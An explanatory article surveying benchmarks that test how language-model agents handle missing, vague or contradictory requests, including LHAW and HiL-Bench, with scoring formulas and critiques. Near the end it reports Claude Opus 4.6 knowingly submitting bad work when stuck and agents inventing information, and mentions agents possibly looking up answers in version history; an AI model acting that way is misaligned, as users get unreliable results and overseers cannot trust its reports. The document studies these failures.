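# Testing how language models handle underspecified or contradictory requests, and grading how hard such requests are

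## What makes a request underspecified or contradictory

A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works from requests in ordinary language, and people rarely write down everything they want. A request is underspecified when it leaves out or is vague about something the model needs to know to satisfy the person who wrote it. It is contradictory when no single answer can meet all its demands. Researchers build benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how models handle such requests. Many of these benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools such as a file system or a browser, and that can spend hours or money acting on a misread request.

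Suppose an office manager asks a model to plan a two-day staff workshop. The manager does not say how many people will come, wants the event to be "cheap", and insists on a luxury venue with a tiny budget. That request has three gaps, a gap being one place where a request is missing a detail, is open to several readings, or contradicts itself. A benchmark designer who wanted to study the gaps separately would start from a full version, with all the details given:

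> Plan a two-day workshop for 24 staff in Leeds on 10 and 11 March. Nobody needs a room overnight. Use a mid-priced hotel, and spend no more than £3,000 in total.

Each altered version then introduces one gap and leaves the other details alone.

| Kind of gap | Altered version |
|---|---|
| Missing | Plan a two-day workshop for our staff in Leeds on 10 and 11 March. Nobody needs a room overnight. Use a mid-priced hotel, and spend no more than £3,000 in total. |
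| Ambiguous or vague | Plan a two-day workshop for 24 staff in Leeds on 10 and 11 March. Nobody needs a room overnight. Use a mid-priced hotel, and keep it cheap. |
| Contradictory | Plan a two-day workshop for 24 staff in Leeds on 10 and 11 March. Nobody needs a room overnight. Use a five-star hotel, and spend no more than £300 in total. |

The request in the last row is contradictory because of prices. £300 works out at £6.25 per person per day, which is too little for a five-star hotel. A request for a summary of at least 500 words and at most 200 would be logically contradictory.

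Even the full version has a gap, since Leeds is also a village in Kent, but almost any reader would pick the city. Gaps differ in guessability, which is how likely a model is to fill them correctly without being told. The headcount is much harder to guess than the city.

Researchers classify these requests differently. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information and treats multiple readings as a separate matter, semantic ambiguity. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses the term for missing components, ambiguous words, and expressions whose meaning changes with the perspective or level of detail. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), uses the same three kinds as the table, but one of its examples shows that missing information can be hard to distinguish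 from ambiguity. It classes a database question about "quick pit stops" as missing information because no time limit is defined for "quick". By that reasoning, "cheap" would also count as missing information when no price limit is given.

The distinction still affects how hard a gap is to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that when a request is ambiguous, the competing readings are present in the text. When a request to plan a workshop omits the headcount, nothing in the text marks the omission, so a model can detect it only if it has learned what planning a workshop requires.

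### What a model can do about a gap

Given the version without a headcount, a model can ask a clarifying question before planning. It can make a stated assumption by saying that it is planning for 20 people, or a silent assumption by planning for 20 without saying so. It can also refuse, or defer part of the work, for instance by drafting the agenda and leaving the venue until the manager replies.

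Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, sorted the responses of AI research agents along similar lines. A second model labelled each response as asking for clarification, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no recognition of a problem. A model given that last label may still have detected the problem without mentioning it. The models in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) could often recognise an ambiguous question when told to analyse it, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

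People see more need for clarifying questions than models do. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators judged 100 vague queries, half vague about the user's intent and half vague throughout. Both annotators would have asked a question first on at least 96% of the queries with vague intent and on all of those vague throughout. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, asked on about 2% when its instructions did not encourage it to. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the annotators saw the complete query next to the vague one and so knew exactly what was missing.

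A model that always asked would be tiresome, though. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells the model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the answer in the context or in sources it can consult. For example, an agent with access to the staff calendar may not need to ask about the headcount.

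The weighing can be put in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best default is right, *L* the cost of a wrong assumption, and *c* the cost of asking. A question is worth asking when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If the manager only wants a draft, a wrong headcount might mean ten minutes of rework. With *p* at 0.9, the expected loss is one minute, which is probably less than the loss from interrupting the manager. If the agent is about to pay a non-refundable deposit, the same 10% chance of error justifies asking. Stating the assumption lowers *L*, because the manager can change 20 to 24 before anyone acts on the plan.

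OpenAI gives examples of when a model should assume and when it should ask. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York State and invite a correction. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should find out more first, since a generic card would not be much use. For an agent that can book a business trip to London, OpenAI recommends that it list its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, and wait for approval. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. The company updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the balance between asking and assuming.

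When instructions contradict each other, the one from the source with more authority takes priority, and between sources of equal authority a later message replaces an earlier one. Neither rule resolves the five-star hotel request, because both demands come from the same person in the same message. OpenAI also notes that contradictory information can be a sign of a mistake. The £300, for example, might well be £3,000 with a zero missing. OpenAI advises confirming before any costly action.

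All of this assumes that someone can answer a clarifying question. Many benchmarks send one request, collect one response and grade it. A model that asks "How many people?" instead of producing a plan will usually score zero, so it has to guess. The score then measures how well the model guesses and, if the grader checks, whether it discloses the guess. Real software can impose the same limit. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and accepts only valid code. A question about the runtime environment would break that format, so the recommended answer picks Node.js, a common one, and notes the choice in a code comment.

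### How tests score the response

The designer of the workshop task knows that 24 people are coming and can keep that number as a hidden reference answer. The simplest grader is a program that checks whether the venue seats 24 and the costs total £3,000 or less. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, such automatic checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form.

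Grading open-ended answers usually requires a rubric, which is a list of separate, often weighted criteria, such as whether a plan leaves time for travel. People can apply the rubric, but designers often use a language model instead, called an LLM judge. LLM judges handle free-form text well but can give the same answer different grades, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts.

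Any of these graders can contain a hidden requirement, something it checks that the request never stated. Anthropic's example comes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, and the tests check for it at one particular path, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. For ordinary benchmarks, the guide recommends making everything the grader checks clear from the task description. A benchmark that tests how models handle missing details has to break that rule on purpose. It is fair only if the model can obtain the missing detail or gets credit for saying that it assumed one.

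Trinh and colleagues describe another problem with checking only the final result, which is that an agent can guess a missing requirement correctly and score the same as one that asked. Some designers therefore count questions too. They then need the complete versions of the requests as controls, because a model that always asks would get a perfect score on the altered versions alone. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, reports that its trained agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they chose correctly.

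If a test lets the model ask questions, it needs a way to answer them, usually a simulated user, which is a second language model that holds the missing details and plays the person. To check how realistic such simulators are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. This is a serious bias in a test of how models handle missing details, since a simulated manager who volunteers the headcount removes the need to ask for it. The choice of simulator also affects the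 results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the same agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the user.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so designers often run each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

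pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency.

When requests have gaps, designers who sort tasks into difficulty tiers by pass@k can end up rewarding guessing. A model that picks the headcount at random from four equally likely numbers and does everything else correctly has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 68%, although it has no more information about the workshop on the fourth attempt than on the first. Its pass^4 is 0.4%.

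### How often models meet requirements nobody stated

Gaps in a prompt would hardly matter if models nearly always guessed right. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do. They studied prompts that software developers write once and then use for many customers, where a gap can cause trouble repeatedly. The paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but a first version dates from May 2025, and most of the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

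The team chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 plausible requirements, such as mentioning visa rules or opening with a summary. Some came from prompts already in use, and GPT-4o proposed others by brainstorming or by looking for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. This let the researchers compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not. A Python script or an LLM judge checked each output against each requirement, and a person who reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

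In 41.1% of cases, a model given a prompt that left out a requirement still met that requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. This is an average over Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, of which o3-mini did best with 44.7%. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 in the worst case.

Models filled in 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather if it could affect an activity. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the overall figure was 25.1%. The 41.1% figure therefore depends on the tasks and the kinds of requirement tested. It also depends on what counts as a requirement. Yang and colleagues kept any that at least one of three annotators thought important, including some that many travellers would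 not miss, such as a section on safety for solo travellers.

The finding about stability probably matters more to developers, because a default that works today may stop working after an update they did not choose. The team compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 percentage points, almost twice the share among stated ones. In one update of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. How well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. These results are the basis for the paper's claim that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to regress.

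Developers may also take a long time to notice. If a requirement is relevant to a share *r* of inputs, the model violates it in a share *v* of those, and the developer spots a violation with probability *s*, then the number of outputs to read for a 95% chance of finding the problem is

*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *r* × *v* × *s*).

*N* is about 29 for a requirement that is relevant to one input in five, always easy to spot, and violated by the model half the time. The developer would have to repeat the reading after each change of model or prompt.

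Stating every missing requirement only partly fixes an underspecified prompt, and it can make the prompt contradictory. Models satisfied a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the drop came from conflicts between requirements. In about 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement reduced compliance with the other by more than 5 percentage points. For example, asking for a code explanation that a near-beginner could follow made models less likely to describe error handling or the libraries the code depends on.

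## Deleting details from solvable tasks (LHAW)

Yang and colleagues graded single answers, but an agent can take dozens of steps on a wrong guess. When it fails, the designer needs to know whether the missing details caused the failure or the task was too hard. *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) removes details from tasks that agents can already do. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, released it in February 2026.

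The tasks come from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use external tools, TheAgentCompany gives them office work in a simulated software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro has them change the code of real software projects. Scale's team first ran agents on the original prompts to find which tasks they could solve and to record successful runs. The team was less strict with TheAgentCompany, keeping 13 tasks on which agents earned at least half of the partial credit, though its reference models had fully solved only nine.

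### How the pipeline alters a prompt

A language model splits each prompt into segments, which are short pieces of information such as a filename or a spending limit, and sorts them into four types. Goals describe what to produce, constraints set rules or limits, inputs give the location of the data, and context supplies background such as a company's definition of overtime.

One task from TheAgentCompany asks the agent to take April's attendance data and a list of salary rates, work out each employee's total earnings, and save the result as april-payroll.xlsx. The model scores every segment of such a prompt for guessability and for criticality, which is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value. Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. The pipeline then computes

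priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

and prefers to remove segments with a high priority. The name of the output file has criticality 1, because the grader looks for exactly that file, and guessability 0, so its priority is 1. The name of the attendance file is just as critical, but an agent could find it by listing the folder. With a guessability of 0.5, its priority is 0.5.

The formula has the same form as the expected loss (1 − *p*) × *L* in the previous section, with criticality in place of the loss. But it is coarse because the scores have only three levels. A moderately important detail that nobody could guess gets 0.5, the same as the attendance file, although an agent can look up the file and can only learn the other detail by asking.

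The model also receives a successful run and the grader's checkpoints (the separate conditions that earn partial credit) to make the scores less speculative. It records whether and how early the agent used the segment, and which checkpoints depend on it.

A model then rewrites the prompt in one of three ways. It can delete a segment, blur it (Scale's word is "vaguify") or generalise it ("genericize"). Scale's example is a spreadsheet task with two formatting requirements:

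| Prompt | Colour of the header cells | Alignment of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | Sky blue, with the colour code #87CEEB | Horizontally centred |
| Deleted | No colour named | "in their cells" |
| Blurred | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered" |
| Generalised | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

Deletion left an odd instruction here, since an order to make sure that values are in their cells is a strong hint that a word is missing. Generalising can fail to leave a gap. In the code repository for *LHAW*, the example of a generalised filename changes report.xlsx to output.xlsx, which gives the agent a definite but wrong instruction and no reason to ask about it.

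### Sorting altered versions by repeated trials

The scores are only a model's estimates, so the team ran agents on each altered version, usually three times, and classified the version by the outcomes. The table illustrates the four classes with invented results for the payroll task.

| Detail removed | Three trials | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attendance file | The agent lists the folder, finds April's file and succeeds each time | Benign |
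| Heading of the earnings column | The agent picks the expected heading once and a different one twice | Divergent |
| Name of the output file | The agent chooses a wrong name each time | Outcome-critical |
| Everything about earnings | The agent saves a list of employees each time, which is all the request now asks for | New task |

The pipeline discards versions classed as new tasks, because an agent that completes the request it received has done nothing wrong. Under the repository's rules, the agent should ask only on outcome-critical versions. It should proceed on divergent versions, even though it may fail two times out of three. That rule is hard to defend when mistakes are serious. With *p* at one third, the expected loss is two thirds of *L*, and the burden of a quick question would often be smaller.

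The definitions of "outcome-critical" and "new task" overlap. In its announcement of *LHAW*, Scale calls a version outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without clarification, but agents also consistently fail the original tests when the request has become a new task. Under the repository's definitions, failed trials of an outcome-critical version also end in different states, while trials of a new task all end in the same one. But a "state" is only the pattern of checkpoints passed and failed, so an agent that saves the payroll under a different wrong name in each of three trials could fail the same checkpoints each time and appear to have reached one state.

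An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, therefore has to separate the two classes. It reads the final responses and decides whether every trial reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the altered request as written. If the agent had to assume anything that wasn't in the request, the judge should not count the request as a new task.

Three trials are also too few to tell an impossible guess from an unlikely one. Suppose an agent guesses the missing detail correctly with probability *p* in each trial and otherwise does the task without error. The chance that it fails all *n* trials is

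(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 3, this is 0.8³, or about 51%. More than half of such versions would make the detail look impossible to guess, even though the agent guesses it correctly one time in five. Likewise, an agent that guesses correctly 80% of the time succeeds in all three trials 51% of the time, so the pipeline would call the gap benign even though one user in five gets the wrong result. It takes 14 trials to bring the chance that an agent with a 20% success rate fails every trial below 5%.

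Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing details. For the outcome-critical versions from TheAgentCompany, the models solved only 45% to 63% of the corresponding full versions, even when one success in three attempts counted as solving the task. Some of those versions were probably labeled outcome-critical because the task was hard.

### How much success agents lost and recovered

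Scale released 285 altered tasks. The results below are pass@3 scores averaged over five models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The SWE-Bench Pro averages leave out Opus 4.5.

| Source | Original tasks | Altered versions | Success on full versions | Success on altered versions | Success when agents could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
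| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 13 | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 75 | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the drop from 96% to 44% depends on how many versions of each class the team chose to include, so it does not show how much damage a typical gap does. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions are outcome-critical, 30% are divergent and 20% are benign. Opus 4.5 solved 14%, 73% and 90% of these respectively, which gives 47% overall. If half of the versions had been benign and 20% outcome-critical, the same solve rates would have given about 70%. Many MCP-Atlas versions also have more than one gap, since the 100 prompts are missing 162 segments in total.

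Success also depended on which type of segment was missing. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the versions that lacked context, but only 37% to 42% of those that lacked a goal, constraint or input. The 92% comes from very few versions.

The team gave agents a tool for sending questions to a simulated user. The simulated user was GPT-4.1, with access to the full version of the task and a list of the missing details. The agents' instructions also warned that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Few real users give such warnings, so agents probably asked questions in a larger share of trials than they would in ordinary use.

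Even with this help, Opus 4.5 improved only from 47% to 78% on MCP-Atlas, where it had solved the full version of every task. Poor questions may explain part of the shortfall. An LLM judge reviewed the trials in which agents asked questions, and the most common fault it found was combining several questions into one. It also found that agents had asked too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those that failed.

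### The value and cost of a question

Scale also measured gain per question, which is the rise in pass@3 in percentage points divided by the number of questions the agent asked across all trials. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 trials (0.17 points per question), while GPT-5.2 asked about 480 (0.07 points per question).

The measure favours agents that rarely ask, so it needs to be read alongside the total gain. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio, 0.24, but gained only 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 had a ratio of 0.04 but gained 6.5 points, so a user who cares more about the result than about interruptions might prefer it.

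Gain per question also attributes any change in score between the two sets of runs to the questions, whatever the cause. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average partial credit was 7 points higher when the tool was available. The warning about missing information may have made it more careful, or the difference may be chance. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence that questions helped.

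In a further experiment on the MCP-Atlas versions, the team added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions describing how busy the user was. In one version, the user was a supervisor sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, and the agent was told not to guess. In another, a standard user had other work but was available for necessary questions. In a third, the user was a busy executive, and the agent was told to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

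| Persona | Questions in 300 trials | Gain in partial credit, in points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Scale concluded that agents ask fewer questions and get more from each when the user's time is more valuable. That is true when the busy executive is compared with the supervisor. But compared with no persona, the executive's note cut the questions by a third and the gain from them by 28%, so Sonnet 4.5 was hardly more selective. It did respond to the kind of missing detail, asking 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical versions with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign versions with the executive. Two of the notes also include explicit instructions on whether to guess, so the experiment partly measures how well Sonnet 4.5 follows instructions.

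### Why a blurred detail can mislead more than a missing one

A blurred prompt usually contains more information than one with the detail deleted. For example, "a specific shade of blue" rules out green. But agents did worse with blurred prompts when the team compared the three methods on about 230 candidate versions each from TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the versions with deletions, 27.5% of the generalised ones and 19.2% of the blurred ones.

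One possible reason is that vague wording can make a request look complete. If "save to report.xlsx" becomes "save to the file", the new phrase implies that the agent already knows which file. The agent may pick the most likely one, perhaps the one it just read, and overwrite the source data. If the destination is deleted instead, the agent has no phrase to match to a file and may be more likely to look for a convention in the folder. The success rates alone can't confirm this explanation, and the candidates came from a small number of office tasks.

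The result may not generalise either. *AM-Bench* (2026), a later agent benchmark, found the reverse for goals, with success 12.5 percentage points lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous.

### Guessing well without asking

On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of the full versions and 79% of the altered ones, the highest score of the four models tested there. Its score on the altered versions was still 79% when it could ask questions, which it did in only 11% of trials.

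An agent with access to the code could evidently guess many of the deleted details. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built each prompt in *SWE-Bench Pro* from a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests expect. They intended the problem statement to be enough on its own. The agent also gets the whole codebase, where it can see how similar functions are named and how they handle errors, so it may be able to work out details that look impossible to guess from the prompt.

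An agent might also have looked up the answer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) removed the projects' version history from the test environments because it could contain the finished fix, and they found instructions that gave away parts of the solution. There is no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 used the history or these hints in Scale's trials. Some of the original prompts instead omitted things the tests required, which is one reason OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. Scale's selection of solvable tasks should have removed many of the broken ones.

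Sonnet 4.5 had useful questions to ask, despite the lack of any gain. On the 31 outcome-critical versions, it solved 45% without the tool and 48% with it, compared with 96% of the full versions. About half the time, it failed when one question could have gotten it the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its SWE-Bench Pro trials, and its overall score rose from 69% to 91%.

Sonnet 4.5's 45% is also a problem for the labels, since agents are supposed to fail outcome-critical versions consistently. GPT-5.2 solved none of them without asking, but solved all of the divergent and benign versions. Those results match the definitions exactly, which suggests that the labels were based on GPT-5.2's own trials. Whether a missing detail can be guessed depends on the agent and the environment, so a gap that stops one model may not stop another.

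If GPT-5.2's trials did set the labels, part of its 22-point gain may also be luck. A version that GPT-5.2 could solve 20% of the time would have about an even chance of failing three times and being labeled outcome-critical. On three new attempts, GPT-5.2 would solve that version at least once 49% of the time without asking anything. Setting the labels with one batch of trials and measuring the models with another would avoid this problem.

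### Reuse by others, and the limits Scale gives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reused 84 of the altered versions in more than 6,000 runs. They supplied the missing detail at set fractions of a normal run's length, rather than waiting for agents to ask. On MCP-Atlas, agents that never received a missing goal had a pass@3 of 40%, compared with 80% on the full version. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through raised the score to 78%, but supplying it at 30% raised it to only 50%, and at 70% it came too late to help. Missing inputs did less harm at first, because agents could search for the data, and supplying them halfway through still helped a little.

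These runs also show why anyone who reuses the altered prompts should test the full prompts again. On the MCP-Atlas tasks where the altered prompt lacked a constraint, agents succeeded only 12% of the time with either the full or the altered prompt, so the test could not measure the effect of removing the constraint. In Scale's own runs, every model had solved at least 87% of the MCP-Atlas tasks when given the full prompt. Three of the models were the same in both studies, so the difference probably lies in the set-up or the grading.

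How often a model asks also depends on the set-up. Gulati and colleagues gave agents a similar tool and the same warning on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Scale had reported 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on its 13 tasks from that benchmark.

Scale's researchers acknowledge that their pipeline changes only the prompt, so an agent may still find the missing detail in its environment. They rely on repeated trials to identify such gaps as benign. They left out contradictory and ambiguous requests, although some of their blurred prompts are nearly ambiguous. The gaps are synthetic, and the team still plans to compare them with ambiguities selected by people. Gain per question counts interruptions but doesn't measure how much they burden the user, so it can't be used to determine whether the benefit of GPT-5.2's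 480 questions outweighed the disruption.

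## Gaps that cannot be guessed (HiL-Bench)

Scale ran agents on each altered request in *LHAW* to find out which gaps they could guess. For HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, Scale had people write gaps that no agent should be able to guess. Trinh and colleagues wanted a test that an agent could not pass by luck without asking questions.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Annotators with expertise in these fields put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all.

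| Kind of gap | Share | Software example | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | The request does not give the value a parser should return when it fails | The request is about "overcrowded" schools, and nothing defines the word |
| Ambiguous | 36% | The program must handle one part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it or normalising it | The request covers "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from user to user |
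| Contradictory | 22% | One requirement gives administrators a special privilege, and guidance from another source says otherwise | The request is for statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones |

The annotators could change the code, the database and its documentation as well as the request. The team also merged each software project's version history into a single entry, so agents could not look up the answers there.

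### Seven criteria and two admission tests

Reviewers rejected any gap that failed one of seven criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly occur in real work |
| Criticality | Work that leaves the gap unresolved is wrong or unusable |
| Objectivity | There is one correct answer, with exact values or behaviour |
| Vast search space | The agent cannot find the answer by guessing, trying every option or searching within its step limit |
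| Independence | The answer to one gap does not reveal the answer to another |
| No contamination | The answer exists only in the benchmark's hidden list |
| Non-contrived | The gap grows out of the existing task |

The vast search space criterion does the most to prevent guessing. A missing detail must have a very large number of possible values, as a colour code or a timeout in milliseconds does. HiL-Bench excludes common defaults, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer could guess them. Contradictions often have only a few possible resolutions, so the criterion instead requires that the agent have no basis for choosing among them. An agent that picks one of two conflicting requirements at random may still be right half the time.

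A task also qualified only if reference models succeeded at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and at least one model succeeded about 90% of the time when given every answer. This shows that the gaps are the main obstacle.

The 5% limit applies to whole tasks, so it doesn't guarantee that each gap is hard to guess. If an agent fills each of four gaps correctly with probability *g*, and the guesses are independent, it fills all four with probability *g*⁴. That is below 5% for any *g* up to 0.47, so a task could pass the test even if an agent could guess each of its gaps almost half the time. The human reviewers, who checked every task in five or six rounds, had to catch such gaps.

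### How Ask-F1 scores questions

Agents can send questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses Llama-3.3-70B to compare each question with the hidden list, and returns the stored answer if the question targets a gap. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It also rejects questions that are too broad and resolves at most one gap per question.

The benchmark then scores the agent's questions:

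question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

gap recall = gaps closed / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and closes four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

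Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions but not repeated ones, so Trinh and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that an agent cannot raise its score by spamming questions. If an agent asked four relevant questions and then reworded them 46 times, all 50 would count as relevant, and its Ask-F1 would be 89%. Repetition cannot raise recall, though, so an agent that closes a quarter of the gaps can score at most 40%.

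Repeated questions do not seem to have inflated the published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54.3%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It closed 61.2% of an average of 3.99 gaps, also about 2.4. The two numbers match almost as closely for every other model, on both kinds of task, so either the models hardly ever repeated a relevant question or the scoring code ignores repeats.

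The tool makes some mistakes. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. At that 91% rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 69% of the time. Otherwise, it would have to rephrase at least one question that the tool had wrongly rejected.

Real people make worse errors. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), 19 people answered agents' questions about planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. HiL-Bench's tool gives a complete and correct answer to any question it accepts, so an agent that does well on the benchmark may still struggle to get the same information from a colleague.

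### Results for the first four models

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. Success in the table is pass@3.

| Model | Success with all answers supplied | Success with the question tool | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
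| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These figures come from a revised table, in which the software Ask-F1 scores are consistent with the recall and precision listed beside them. The paper's text still gives average Ask-F1 scores of 40.5% for database tasks and 37.4% for software, but the averages calculated from the table are 39.1% and 35.0%.

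The HiL-Bench paper attributes the drop in success to poor judgment about when to ask. That is probably right, but the scoring magnifies the drop, because an agent is supposed to close every gap in a task to pass. If an agent closes each of four gaps with probability 0.612, it closes all four in 14% of runs, and does so at least once in three runs 36% of the time. Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61.2%, so its fall from 91% to 39% on the database tasks is about what one would expect.

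By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should have solved less than 1% of the database tasks, but it solved 17%. It may have asked good questions on a few tasks and almost none on the rest. If not, it must have passed some tasks without closing every gap, which the benchmark is designed to prevent.

Ask-F1 doesn't predict success well on software tasks. Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks. Irrelevant questions lower precision, but they don't stop an agent from finishing the task.

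Models closed fewer gaps in software than in databases, except for the two GPT models, which had higher recall on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know a lot about common engineering practice and so guess confidently, while a database's private definitions are easier to recognise as missing. That may explain the results for Claude and Gemini, but it doesn't fit those for the GPT models.

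### How the models failed

An LLM judge classified more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap. In one task about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it wrote a query using a column that was documented as absent from the production database. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions, 6.6 per database task, but nearly two thirds were irrelevant.

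Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In Scale's announcement of the benchmark, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that it did so in nine of 20 "alignment failures" (45%) on database tasks where it had no tool for asking questions. They define an alignment failure as one in which the agent pursues the wrong goal, invents information or knowingly submits bad work. With the tool, the figure was eight of 20. The behaviour seems to persist when Claude can ask questions, but 20 failures are too few to establish a trait of the whole Claude family.

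### Gaps found during work and gaps visible at the start

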